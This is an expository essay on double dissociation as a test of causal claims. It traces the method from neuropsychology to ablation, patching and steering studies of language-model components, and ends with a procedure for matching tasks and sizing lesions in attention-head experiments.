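# Double dissociation as a test of causal claims about neural networks

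## What a double dissociation is

In a double dissociation, damage to part A of a system impairs task X but not task Y, while damage to part B impairs Y but not X. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain injuries affect behaviour, have used this pattern since the 1950s to argue that two mental functions are separate. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* repeats their standard example, in which lesions in Broca's area impair the production of speech and lesions in Wernicke's area impair its comprehension. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, now apply the same test to the components of language models.

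The pattern fits in a table of two lesions by two tasks.

| | Task X | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion to A | Performance falls (target cell) | Performance holds (spared cell) |
| Lesion to B | Performance holds (spared cell) | Performance falls (target cell) |

Scores must fall in two cells and hold in the other two. Both are relative to the undamaged system, so the test also needs a baseline score on each task.

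The top row alone is a single dissociation, in which intervening on A impairs X and spares Y. It doesn't show whether the converse, in the bottom row, also holds. A study that reports only the top row, or less, has a one-way result. "Dissociation" means a very poor score on one task and a normal or much better score on another. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* warns against misreading the term to mean that two brain regions have lost their connection.

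### From Bouillaud to Shallice

*Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) traces the principle to the French physician Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud, quoting him as calling two activities "functionally separate if they can be disrupted in isolation from each other" in 1825. His own test was weaker. According to *Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud, Claude-François Lallemand, and the role of the frontal lobe* (Luzzatti and Whitaker, 2001), he set two conditions for placing speech in the frontal lobes: damage to them must disturb speech, and speech must be preserved when they are intact. Both conditions concern one region and one function, so they test for an association, using a single target cell and its baseline.

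Bouillaud came closer to a dissociation when he remarked that patients who lose their speech may still move the tongue to chew and swallow. Prins and Bastiaanse quote the passage in their history of early aphasia research. The 14 cases he described in detail seemed to support his claim about the frontal lobes, since eight patients had lost speech and had anterior damage, while six had normal speech and intact anterior lobes. Luzzatti and Whitaker later reanalysed all 147 cases in one of the two casebooks he had drawn on, and found frontal lesions without speech disorders and speech disorders without frontal lesions. Almost all the patients with speech disorders had damage in the left hemisphere, a pattern Bouillaud had not noticed.

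The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber gave the first clear operational definition in 1955. As Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010), Teuber started from the finding that damage to both temporal lobes impairs visual discrimination. If the same patients can still tell objects apart by touch, the temporal lobes might serve vision in particular. Alternatively, both abilities might depend on the temporal lobes, with visual discrimination being the more vulnerable of the two. Teuber called this "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization". To distinguish between the two explanations, he asked for a second lesion, at a different site, that impairs touch and spares vision. He considered this crossed result conclusive proof, but later writers did not.

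Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped the condition about different sites. They wanted to know whether the mind has separate components, wherever in the brain they might be, and two patients with opposite patterns of loss were enough for that.

The memory patients HM and KF make such a pair. Surgeons had removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of HM's brain, and he could no longer commit new events to long-term memory. His short-term memory was intact, and he could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. KF had left parietal damage from a head injury. Given two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he learned new pairs of words at a normal rate. In the dominant model of the 1960s, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. HM fits that model, since the surgery could have removed something else that long-term memory needs, but the model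 cannot explain how KF learned word pairs normally with such a poor short-term memory. When Elizabeth Warrington first described KF's case to her colleague Tim Shallice, he told her that it was "theoretically impossible". The two cases moved opinion towards a model with a second route into long-term memory.

Comparing two patients requires assuming that their minds had the same structure before their injuries. Researchers studying a neural network do not need this assumption, because they can apply lesion A, restore the network to its original state, and then apply lesion B.

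In 1988, Shallice made the definition more precise. He called a dissociation a "resource artefact" if it arises from damage to a single system because one task demands more of that system than another. For example, a patient may read common words but not rare ones because rare words are harder, so the pattern can be explained without two reading systems. According to Davies, Shallice then showed that comparing each patient's two scores, along the rows of the table, is not enough. The two patients must also be compared on each task, down the columns: the patient with lesion B must do better than the patient with lesion A on task X, and the patient with lesion A must do better on task Y. If the patients had lost different amounts of a single resource, and if losing more of it never improves performance, the more severely damaged patient could not do better on either task. This pattern therefore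 rules out a resource artefact. It does not rule out every other explanation, and Shallice did not claim that it did.

### Parts of a language model, and ways to intervene on them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. The numbers a layer produces are its activations. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, defines a neuron as one position in a list of these numbers. In the transformer, the dominant design, a layer usually contains a feedforward network and an attention block. The attention block consists of several attention heads, each of which carries information between token positions.

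A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction is a vector in this space, for example 0.6 of one neuron plus 0.8 of another, with the same weights on every input. A subspace contains all the weighted sums of two or more independent directions. Directions matter because the concepts a model represents often do not line up with individual neurons, but finding them requires an additional tool, such as a trained classifier. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections among them, that accounts for the model's behaviour on a particular task.

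Ablation is the network's counterpart of a lesion. The researcher removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on a different input. The choice affects which components appear to matter. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. When researchers use a hypothesis to predict how the output should change, they call the same operation an interchange intervention. Steering adds a direction to the model's activations, or subtracts one, while the model runs to change what it does.

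In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier to predict a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from the model's activations. Probing changes nothing inside the model, so its results cannot fill any cell of the table. The probe may also have learned a property that merely correlates with the one of interest.

For the interventions there is a standard measure, the indirect effect, which Mueller and colleagues write in this way:

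IE = m(V = v | x) − m(do(V = v′) | x)

Here V is the component, v is the value it takes naturally on input x, v′ is the value the researcher replaces it with, and m is a score, such as the probability of the correct answer. The "do" marks a value the researcher has imposed. The average of this difference over a task's items is the entry for one cell. A double dissociation requires a large drop in the two target cells and almost none in the two spared cells.

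Teuber's condition about different sites matters again with these methods, because claims about a network are usually about particular components. A researcher who finds A and B by automated search has to check that they are different. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes searches for sets of attention heads whose ablation makes a model's text resemble that of a patient with a given language disorder. In 13 pairs of "Broca" and "Wernicke" lesions, each pair from the same model and task, the two lesions shared a median of 54% of their heads. Two random lesions would overlap by that much only if each covered roughly half of the model's heads. Such a pair can still produce a crossed table, but the difference would have to come from the heads that belong to only one of the lesions.

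### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Papers in this literature often conflate three claims about a component. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it impairs the behaviour. It is sufficient if restoring its state, or adding it where it was absent, produces the behaviour. It is specific if intervening on it does not affect other behaviours.

Ablation provides evidence about whether a component is necessary for a function. The main assumption of lesion studies, according to *From Action to Cognition*, is that if damage to an area produces a deficit, the function somehow depends on that area. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) gives ablation the same role in research on attention heads. The absence of a deficit is weaker evidence that a component is unnecessary. Other heads sometimes compensate for an ablated head within the same forward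 pass, which is known as self-repair, so an unchanged score does not show that the head normally contributes nothing.

Patching and steering provide evidence about sufficiency. A typical patching experiment takes a run in which the model gives the wrong answer, copies in one component's state from a run in which it gives the right one, and checks whether the model now answers correctly. Sufficiency is always relative to the rest of the network, which still performs most of the computation.

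Neither kind of evidence shows that a component is specific to one behaviour. Mueller and colleagues call a full layer a causal bottleneck, since all the information in the model has to pass through it. If a researcher replaces the layer's activations with those from another input, the model produces exactly the output it would have produced for that input. By the patching test, then, the layer is sufficient for any behaviour. Wiping its activations removes the information for every behaviour, so the layer is necessary too. A researcher who tested only arithmetic could correctly report that layer 12 is necessary and sufficient for arithmetic, even though it is also necessary and sufficient for French grammar.

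Lesioning a small component can impair more than one task, just as removing a whole layer can, but the lack of specificity is less obvious. The lesions in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* were found by searching for a particular impairment in narrative text, but they also damaged short factual performance. Out of 15 short-answer items, the intact models got a median of 8.5 right, and the lesioned models got 4. Patching the activity of all the lesioned heads back in returned the median to 8. Ablation and restoration therefore both had clear effects on a task that the search did not target. The paper traces the damage on both tasks to what these heads compute while the model processes the prompt.

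In human patients too, a single lesion of the association cortex can impair the ability to calculate, assemble shapes and understand grammatically complex sentences, because all three depend on spatial reasoning. A neurologist who tested only calculation might wrongly conclude that the area is specialised for it.

This mistake is especially likely with attention heads. Mueller and colleagues describe them as almost always polysemantic, meaning that one head serves several seemingly unrelated functions, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* lists this among the obstacles to isolating any one function by ablation. Yet Mueller and colleagues find that studies seldom discuss or measure specificity, which they call selectivity. Researchers tend to assume that an explanation will be selective if it uses few components and reproduces the model's behaviour well, but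 the survey concludes that this assumption still needs checking.

The spared cells of the table test whether an effect is specific, but only relative to the other tasks in the table. Teuber's evidence compared vision with touch. He had no evidence on whether the temporal lobes also serve the discrimination of sounds, so he could say that they were involved in visual and not in tactile discrimination, but not that they served vision alone.

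### Two meanings of "single direction"

The phrase "single direction" is confusing because it has two unrelated uses. It can describe a one-way result, as defined above, in which a study shows that A affects X and not Y but doesn't test the converse. It can also mean one vector in activation space, as when researchers report that a single direction controls some behaviour. A study of a single vector may or may not include a second target, and a one-way result may involve neurons or heads rather than a vector.

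Steering with a single vector can look like a double dissociation, because the vector can be added or subtracted. Suppose that adding a formality vector makes a model's dialogue stiff but doesn't affect its legal prose, while subtracting it ruins the legal prose but doesn't affect the dialogue. A table with "add" and "subtract" as its rows would show the pattern of a double dissociation, but both rows are interventions on the same target. One internal quantity can explain all four cells if adding the vector sets it too high for dialogue and subtracting the vector sets it too low for legal prose. Shallice's argument from crossed columns doesn't establish a second component either, because it assumes that more damage never improves performance, and a steered quantity can be too high or too low.

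To show the converse, the researcher would need a second vector, B, and would need to find that manipulating B impairs the legal prose but not the dialogue. The researcher would also have to show that B is not the formality vector with its sign reversed.

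## What the second dissociation adds, and what it leaves open

Suppose tasks X and Y both draw on a single resource, R, which is 1 in the intact system. X fails when R falls below 0.7, and Y fails only when R falls below 0.4. A lesion that reduces R to 0.6 makes X fail and has no effect on Y. This single dissociation occurs because X needs more of R than Y does, even though no part of the system serves only X.

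The psychologist Karl Lashley described a similar real case in 1930, in a passage that Davies quotes. A lesion anywhere in the cortex seriously disturbed rats' habit of running a complex maze if it covered more than 15% of the cortex. Their habit of running a simpler one survived lesions of up to 50%. By those figures, a 30% lesion anywhere in the cortex would dissociate the two habits.

Damage to R cannot produce the converse. For Y to fail, R must be below 0.4, and for X to hold, R must be at least 0.7. The same argument works without thresholds. Let lesion A leave the resource at level a and lesion B leave it at level b, and let x and y be the scores on the two tasks, neither of which ever falls as R rises. In a double dissociation, X is worse after lesion A and Y is worse after lesion B:

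x(a) < x(b), so a < b

y(a) > y(b), so a > b

Both lines cannot be true, so a crossed result cannot come from different amounts of one resource, with X merely the more demanding task.

Each line compares the two lesions on one task, which is the column comparison that Shallice required. Without it, damage to a single resource can look like a double dissociation. Suppose that X declines in proportion to R, while Y stays high until R is low and then drops sharply. A mild lesion might leave X at 70% and Y at 95%, and a severe one might leave X at 30% and Y at 10%. The mild lesion harms X more than Y, and the severe lesion harms Y more than X. But scores on both tasks are lower after the severe lesion, as we would expect if both tasks depended on R. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, finds that patterns of this kind are rather easy to obtain in neural networks.

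Labelling the scores "normal" and "impaired" only partly solves the problem. If the cutoff for a normal score is 80, a patient who scores 79 on X counts as impaired and one who scores 81 does not, although the difference may be noise. Davies therefore gives more weight to a significant difference in each column than to whether the better score is in the normal range.

The proof assumes that both scores move in the same direction as R. A quantity that can be too high as well as too low, like the formality vector in the steering example, breaks this assumption. Each lesion must also affect the scores only through R, so that the same curve for X and the same curve for Y hold after either lesion. If lesion A deletes units and lesion B deletes connections, the curves may differ. Even when these assumptions hold, the proof shows only that the lesions differ in something besides how much of one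 resource they leave. It does not yet identify the separate parts.

### How one process can mimic a crossed result

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, objected that one process can produce double dissociations as well as single dissociations. They also objected to the assumption of selective influence, which is that a manipulation changes one process and leaves the others alone. They thought most psychologists at the time would reject that assumption as false.

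A hypothetical language model shows how changes to a single quantity can produce a double dissociation. The quantity, caution, controls how readily the model declines to answer. Task X consists of questions that have no answer, so the model should decline them. Task Y consists of hard questions that do have answers. Lesion A lowers caution, and the score on X falls because the model makes up answers. Lesion B raises caution, and the score on Y falls because the model declines too often. Each lesion impairs only one task, even though both act on the same quantity.

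Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stronger test, reversed association, which they defined as any nonmonotonic relation between two tasks. Each condition can be plotted as a point, with its score on X on the horizontal axis and its score on Y on the vertical. If one process drives both tasks, and each score either only rises or only falls as that process increases, the points must lie on a curve that only rises or only falls. Two lesions with a crossed result give two points, which a falling curve can always fit. The test therefore needs at least three conditions, with both scores changing in the same direction between one pair and in opposite directions between another.

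| Condition | Score on X | Score on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion 1 | 40 | 30 |
| Lesion 2 | 60 | 70 |
| Lesion 3 | 80 | 50 |

In this invented example, scores on both tasks improve from lesion 1 to lesion 2. From lesion 2 to lesion 3, the score on X improves further and the score on Y gets worse, so no curve that only rises or only falls passes through all three points.

Even with the intact network as a third condition, a clean double dissociation can come from a single process if the two lesions push that process in opposite directions. Suppose that the cautious model scores 90 on both tasks when intact, 40 on X and 90 on Y after lesion A, and 90 on X and 40 on Y after lesion B. No two of these conditions differ in the same direction on both tasks, so there is no reversed association. The intact model has a moderate level of caution, and one lesion leaves it with too little while the other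 leaves it with too much.

Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, asked what a reversed association shows beyond the existence of two processes. They compared a single-process model with six two-process models, which differ in whether each task has a process to itself and in whether the level of one process fixes the level of the other (making the processes "functionally dependent"). They found that what a reversed association rules out depends on how much the researcher assumes.

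| Assumption | Models that a reversed association rules out |
|---|---|
| At least one task score may both rise and fall as a process increases | None |
| Each score only rises or only falls with each process | The single process |
| In addition, the link between dependent processes only rises or only falls | The single process, and dependent processes that each serve one task |
| All of these relations run in the same direction | The single process, and every model with dependent processes |

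Dunn and Kirsner claimed that a reversed association can occur only when the processes are functionally independent. Kadlec and van Rooij refuted this with a counterexample. Let the score on task X be p₁ + p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the levels of two processes, and let p₂ = −p₁², so the first process completely determines the second. The score on X is then p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and falls after that. If the score on task Y depends on p₁ alone and rises with it, both scores rise at first, and then X falls while Y keeps rising. This is a reversed association, even though the two processes are not functionally independent.

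Under the strictest assumption, in the last row of the table, an ordinary crossed result is enough to reject a single process, as the proof above shows, so a researcher no longer needs a reversed association. This assumption is often plausible for ablation, if removing more of a component never helps, but much less plausible for steering. Even under this assumption, three two-process models remain possible. In one of them, both processes serve both tasks, so neither a crossed result nor a reversed association can show that each task has its own process.

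### Crossing the two manipulations

*How to test cognitive theory with fMRI* (Chatham and Badre, 2014) discusses the same problem in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates neural activity from changes in blood oxygen. In imaging, a double dissociation means that one brain region is more active in condition A than in condition B and another region shows the reverse, without damage to either region.

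Their main example is a 2011 experiment by Kaller and colleagues that used a version of the Tower of London, a planning puzzle. It varied how clearly the goal determined the order of the moves (goal ambiguity) and how far people had to search through interdependent moves (search depth). The two factors had roughly additive effects on reaction times, which could reflect either two separate resources or one resource for difficult planning. The imaging results were crossed, with the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (an area towards the front of the brain) responding more to goal ambiguity and the right responding more to search depth.

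Chatham and Badre call this result "something of a marvel" because such clean crossings are rare, but they can still explain it with one process. In their explanation, both factors only change how many moves people must look ahead, ambiguity by a little and depth by a lot. The crossed pattern follows if the left region responds most to short look-ahead and the right region to long look-ahead. They don't believe this account of the two regions, but use it to show that, in principle, a single process can always explain a crossed two-by-two table.

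Their remedy is a 2×2×2 design with two levels of ambiguity, two levels of depth and two regions. If there are two processes, ambiguity should affect only the left region and depth should affect only the right, whatever the level of the other factor.

| Condition | Left region | Right region |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity, low depth | Low activity | Low activity |
| High ambiguity, low depth | High activity | Low activity |
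| Low ambiguity, high depth | Low activity | High activity |
| High ambiguity, high depth | High activity | High activity |

A single-process account has to place all four conditions on one scale. If look-ahead increases from the top row to the bottom, activity in the left region must rise, fall and rise again as look-ahead grows. Chatham and Badre consider a response that reverses twice so unlikely that the single-process account becomes "practically untenable".

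The argument depends on the two factors adding up along the scale. If ambiguity lengthened look-ahead in shallow problems but shortened it in deep ones, the last two rows would swap places and activity in the left region would rise and fall only once, a much more plausible pattern. The design therefore makes a single process implausible but does not rule it out.

In a neural network, a researcher can build the same design by measuring X and Y with no lesion, lesion A alone, lesion B alone, and both lesions. If A and B make separate contributions, removing B should have no effect on X whether or not A is in place. With both lesions, both scores fall below those of the intact network, a condition the cautious model lacked. The scores also move in opposite directions between lesions A and B, so the result is a reversed association. In the cautious model, lesion A lowers caution and lesion B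 raises it, so applying both would tend to cancel out and restore the scores. A double lesion that wrecks the whole network would also lower both scores, so the design needs a third task that should survive the lesion, to detect such general damage.

### A reading network with opposite deficits

Ruling out a single process does not establish that the two tasks use separate modules. Artificial networks are useful for testing the inference to separate modules because their builders know the architecture. The networks in this debate are connectionist models, small neural networks that psychologists train on simplified human tasks and then damage.

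The best-known experiment, in Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), concerns deep dyslexia, a reading disorder after brain damage in which patients make errors of meaning, such as reading "forest" as "tree". One patient had more trouble with concrete words, which name things one can perceive, and another had more trouble with abstract words.

| Patient | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
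|---|---|---|
| CAV | 36% | 55% |
| PW | 67% | 13% |

PW read concrete words better than abstract words, and CAV showed the reverse. Each patient also outscored the other on the kind of word they read better. But neither patient read either kind normally, so each deficit was worse for one kind of word without being confined to it.

Plaut used a network that he and Tim Shallice had built earlier. In *Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) explain that deep dyslexia is hard to account for because semantic errors occur with so many other symptoms, including visual errors and an advantage for concrete words. According to Bullinaria, the network had 32 units for letters in particular positions, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds. Hidden layers of 10 units each connected spelling to meaning and meaning to sound. Further layers of 10 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the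 meaning and sound units, which pulled a rough pattern of activity towards a stable, correct one. The training set contained 40 words, and the concrete words had more meaning features than the abstract ones.

Removing connections from the letter units to the first hidden layer mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired concrete words. Bullinaria's explanation is that concrete words have more features of meaning and so benefit more from clean-up, while abstract words have fewer and rely more on the direct connections from spelling. The network had no separate component for either kind of word, and both kinds passed through both sites.

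*Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) reports a second, more troubling result: random damage to either site could produce either deficit. The typical effect depended on the site, but the effect of an individual lesion also depended on which connections it happened to remove. Plaut concluded that results from single patients need caution, since lesions of the same size could have different effects. Two patients chosen for their opposite deficits might have lesions at the same site.

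Malharin and colleagues re-examined this finding in a simpler network, which had less scope for a division of labour. It had no hidden layer. Its 51 letter units were connected to 113 meaning units, which were also connected to one another. The training set had 60 concrete words and 20 abstract ones. They trained 10 versions of the network from different random starting weights and stopped when the network was about equally accurate on both kinds of word. They then made 10 copies of each version, which gave 100 simulated patients, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at one of the two sites. They measured error as the distance between the network's output and the correct pattern of meaning.

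Damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually caused more trouble with abstract words than with concrete ones, but at every level of damage some simulated patients showed the reverse. Damage to the connections among the meaning units caused more trouble with concrete words, except in a few borderline cases at low levels of damage. Malharin and colleagues count the first result as a double dissociation produced by damage to one site, and the second as evidence that a partial division of labour had emerged even in this simple network.

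The first result is weaker than it sounds. The criterion required only that some networks did worse on concrete words and others on abstract words. If random lesions have variable effects and the average difference is modest, a few networks out of 100 will show a difference in the opposite direction. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, made this argument about their own single-route network, whose apparent double dissociations were the expected tails of a bell curve. A researcher who chooses the most extreme lesion in each direction can always assemble a convincing pair from such a distribution.

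Neither site handled only one kind of word, but the two did make different contributions on average. In both studies, damage near the spelling units tended to harm abstract words, and damage among the meaning connections tended to harm concrete ones.

### Small networks and the word "module"

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in 1995 that a fully distributed network, in which many units each make a small contribution, can produce only single dissociations. Their argument starts with the way regular items support one another during training. The word "tint" is regular because "dint" and similar words have the same vowel sound, while "pint" is irregular. In Bullinaria's reading model, extra training on "dint" improved the output for "tint", extra training on "pint" made it worse, and training on the unrelated word "comb" had little effect. Because of this support, the network learns regular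 items sooner, and by the end of training their outputs are further from the threshold at which an answer counts as wrong.

Damage reverses this process. As a network loses connections, its outputs drift back towards the threshold, and the items closest to it fail first. Irregular items failed before regular ones whether the damage came from deleting hidden units, deleting connections, shrinking all the weights or adding random noise to the weights. Distance from the threshold corresponds to R in the opening example, and the converse dissociation, in which regular items fail first, does not occur.

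Earlier simulations had seemed to contradict this, but Bullinaria and Chater attributed those results to the small size of the networks. In a small network, one unit can have such a large effect on certain items that it acts as a module in its own right. Bullinaria measures this with a ratio:

C = cᵢⱼ / Σₖ cᵢₖ

Here cᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit j to output unit i (the activity of j multiplied by the weight of its connection to i), and the denominator is the sum of all contributions to that output. Positive and negative contributions can cancel, so one contribution may be larger than the total. In a network with 30 hidden units, many contributions were larger than the total, and removing them made the output swing wildly. With 100 hidden units, very few were. Bullinaria and Chater found that apparent double dissociations always turned into single ones as their networks became more distributed.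 Avoiding the artefact could take tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units needed for the task.

This criterion casts further doubt on the opposite deficits that Malharin and colleagues obtained from one site. Their words had three or four letters, and the network had one input unit for each possible letter in each position. A meaning unit therefore received at most four direct contributions from a word's spelling, so deleting one connection could remove a quarter of them or more. Each meaning unit also had connections from the other 112 meaning units, and losing one of these should usually matter less. Results did vary less after damage to those connections, and this was the site where almost all the deficits went the same way.

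In *The Role of Frequency in Modeling Double Dissociations*, Gonnerman, Harm and Andersen responded to Bullinaria and Chater's argument about rules and exceptions that how often an item occurs in training also matters. In a 1993 model of the English past tense, Virginia Marchman found that regular verbs were more vulnerable than irregular ones, the opposite of what Bullinaria and Chater predicted. But she had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Bullinaria reproduced the reversal and attributed it to frequency, since frequent items also end up further from the threshold.

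He then found an exception to the 1995 claim. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how much more often the irregular ones appeared. When they appeared about 30 times as often, the effects of frequency and regularity roughly balanced. Deleting hidden units and deleting connections then produced a true crossover between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones, for particular amounts of damage, in a fully distributed network. The crossover required two opposing factors in the items and two types of damage that affected them at different rates. It is consistent with the proof, which requires the same performance curves to hold after both lesions. A double dissociation is therefore weaker evidence for separate parts when the lesions are of different types.

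Such a balance has a parallel in real languages, where frequency and irregularity go together because rare irregular words tend to become regular or disappear. Bullinaria himself, though, asks whether the balance is "rather unnatural".

Bullinaria sees little disagreement with Plaut beyond whether to call the two sites in Plaut's network modules. He accepts that the sites contribute to different degrees to concrete and abstract words, and that damaging them gives opposite deficits. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used "module" for a system that is innate, hard-wired and encapsulated (unable to draw on information held elsewhere in the mind). The psychologist Max Coltheart defined modules without requiring any of those properties. Bullinaria suggests avoiding the word.

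Terminology explains the opposite effects of damage at two different sites, but not opposite effects of damage at the same site. On Bullinaria's argument, opposite effects at the same site should disappear in larger networks, while Malharin and colleagues treat them as a genuine double dissociation without modularity. Plaut's hidden layers had only 10 units each, well below the 30 that gave Bullinaria unstable results on a different task. Repeating the lesions in much wider versions of Plaut's network would directly test whether the effects disappear.

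### What kind of inference it is

In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), Chater went further than he had with Bullinaria. He used examples from ordinary life to reject the double dissociation as a general principle for discovering the structure of the mind.

Chater argues that two tasks can dissociate to any degree while sharing almost all of their machinery. For example, one person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Nearly all of the machinery is the same for both foods, and the difference lies in some small chemical process, so the allergies don't show that people digest the two foods in separate systems.

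The specialised parts need not be exclusive to one task either. A blister on one part of the hand may ruin an athlete's javelin throw but barely affect their shot put, while a blister elsewhere on the hand may do the reverse. Both events use the whole hand, but they put pressure on different places.

Chater's last example creates the most difficulty for ablation studies. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally use the legs and the right hand. A person with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left but can no longer write. A person with injured legs can still write from a chair but can't pick fruit. This is a double dissociation, even though both tasks normally use both parts of the body, and may use them to the same degree. The tasks differ only in which injury a person can work around. The same could happen in a transformer with self-repair, where other heads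 may compensate for an ablation in the spared task but not in the impaired one.

Despite this, Chater thinks that evidence from damage can constrain theories, and that even a single dissociation may do so if a whole class of models cannot reproduce it. Bullinaria describes a patient, WB, who could read 90% of real words but not the simplest invented ones. Networks with a single route from spelling to sound have difficulty reproducing this pattern. They can reproduce the reverse, as in the patient KT, who read all regular and invented words correctly but only 47% of irregular words. WB's result is informative because it conflicts with a specific model. Chater thinks each such case has to be judged on its own merits.

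Davies agrees that the inference is not a logical one, but he doesn't think this is much of an objection, because no evidence in empirical science entails the theory that explains it. Scientists infer the explanation that best fits the evidence and their background knowledge, and he thinks neuropsychologists do the same with double dissociations. He points out that papers have questioned what double dissociations prove, while reaction times have not been challenged in the same way. A double dissociation only has to shift the balance of support between competing theories, as the one between patients HM and KF did for theories of memory.

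On this view, a double dissociation is better evidence than a single one because it rules out certain rival explanations, above all a difference in task difficulty. The two tasks may still rely on entirely separate systems, on systems that share some parts, or on exactly the same parts in different proportions. Davies cites an example from Shallice of a double dissociation without discrete parts. One patient can see at 9 degrees from the centre of the visual field but not at 15, and another can see at 15 but not at 9, yet the cells that serve these positions belong to a continuous map.

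Davies and Chater are closer than their conclusions suggest, since both reject a general rule for interpreting double dissociations and want to judge the evidence case by case. They differ over how much weight to give the crossed pattern before anyone examines the particular case. Chater gives it little because he can construct crossed results from almost any architecture, while Davies gives it more because a theory with separate parts often explains the pattern more simply than its rivals do. Neither position depends on using lesions rather than imaging. Chater extends his doubts to fMRI, although *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* argues that dissociations in patients support better inferences than the function-to-structure reasoning common in cognitive neuroscience.

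Inference from patients assumes that damage can remove or impair components of the mind but cannot add new ones, which Coltheart calls subtractivity. This assumption holds by construction in an ablated network with fixed weights. A researcher can also test the rival explanations in ways a neurologist cannot with a patient. If a back-up component might explain the result, the researcher can ablate that component too. If the result might come from an unlucky choice of units, the researcher can make many random lesions of the same size and measure how often the pattern occurs by chance.

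### Separable contributions

A double dissociation can occur even when both components serve both tasks. Suppose component A contributes 80% of performance on task X and component B contributes 20%, and the shares are reversed for task Y. Removing A leaves X at 20% and Y at 80%, and removing B leaves X at 80% and Y at 20%. If a task counts as intact whenever performance is above 70%, these results form a perfect double dissociation, with no sign that A contributes to Y.

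A double dissociation supports the claim that components A and B make separable causal contributions, meaning that lesioning A impairs task X more than lesioning B does, and the reverse is true for task Y. The components may be overlapping regions of a layer, or subspaces that dissociate when individual neurons do not. Either component may also contribute to other tasks, but the lesions must be comparable in severity for the effect sizes to be meaningful.

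Encapsulation is a separate claim, about what information a component can use. Attention head A might read from the output of every earlier layer, including information that matters only for Y, and ablating it could still impair X alone. To show that A is encapsulated, a researcher would have to change the information that matters only for Y and find that A's output stays the same. Ablating A cannot show this, because it removes the output the researcher would need to observe.

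## Choosing the tasks, the components and the intervention

To test a claim about two components, a researcher first has to turn it into a prediction for each of the four cells. Suppose the claim is that a language model uses one set of attention heads, A, to recall which continent a city is in, and another set, B, to recall which language people speak there. With invented thresholds, the predictions might be:

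| | Continent questions | Language questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion to A | Score falls by at least 30 points | Score falls by at most 5 points |
| Lesion to B | Score falls by at most 5 points | Score falls by at least 30 points |

Researchers have to set the thresholds before the experiment. Otherwise, they can call a 12-point drop an impairment where they predicted one and noise where they predicted none. They should also specify the kind of component in their predictions, in this case attention heads, because a network can show a double dissociation between subspaces but not between neurons.

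The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the predictions for all four cells.
2. Choose two tasks with the same format, similar baseline scores and the same chance level.
3. Locate A and B using one set of items, and test the lesions on another.
4. Make the two lesions the same size.
5. Compare them with many random lesions of that size in the same layers.

### Matching the tasks

If the continent questions were multiple-choice and the language questions open-ended, a crossed result might only separate the heads that pick an option from the heads that produce a word. Models seem to have machinery for picking options. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) generally found strong evidence that a model first represents the position of the correct option and then retrieves its letter. Damage to that machinery would lower multiple-choice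 scores on any topic.

The intact model also has to be able to do both tasks. In the same benchmark, GPT-2 Small answers only 3% of a set of school science questions correctly, although guessing among the four options would give 25%. A lesion could hardly lower that score, so the science questions would look spared whatever the researcher removed.

When scores are near the maximum, accuracy can miss a lesion's effect, because the model can become much less confident without changing its answer (*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, 2026). The log-probability of the correct answer registers this drop in confidence.

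Keeping only the items that the intact model gets right puts both tasks at a baseline of 100%, but one task may still fail more easily than the other. If the model gives the correct continent a probability of 95% and the correct language only 45%, a small disturbance will change the language answers first. Matching the tasks on log-probability as well as accuracy reduces this difference.

The chance level of a task limits how far a score can fall. A model that loses an ability completely drops from 100% to about 25% on four-option questions and to about 0% on open questions, so the same damage produces a larger drop on the open questions.

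Neither task should contain the other. If task Y requires everything that task X requires and also some memory, damage to the memory component can impair Y alone. But damage to anything X needs will also impair Y, so no damage can impair X alone, however the network is organised.

### Locating the components and sizing the lesions

Researchers often find A and B by ablating each head in turn and taking those with the largest effects. Some heads rank high partly by luck, because ablating them happened to hurt performance on the sampled items. Their effects will look smaller on new items, so the scores used to select the heads can't also be used to test for the dissociation.

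*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* describes a test with this split on a copying task. All 144 heads ranked almost the same on the discovery and held-out items, with a rank correlation of 0.974. The top five heads from the discovery set also had a larger average effect on the held-out items than two kinds of matched control, each with 1,000 random draws (p = 0.001 for both, about the lowest value that 1,000 draws can give).

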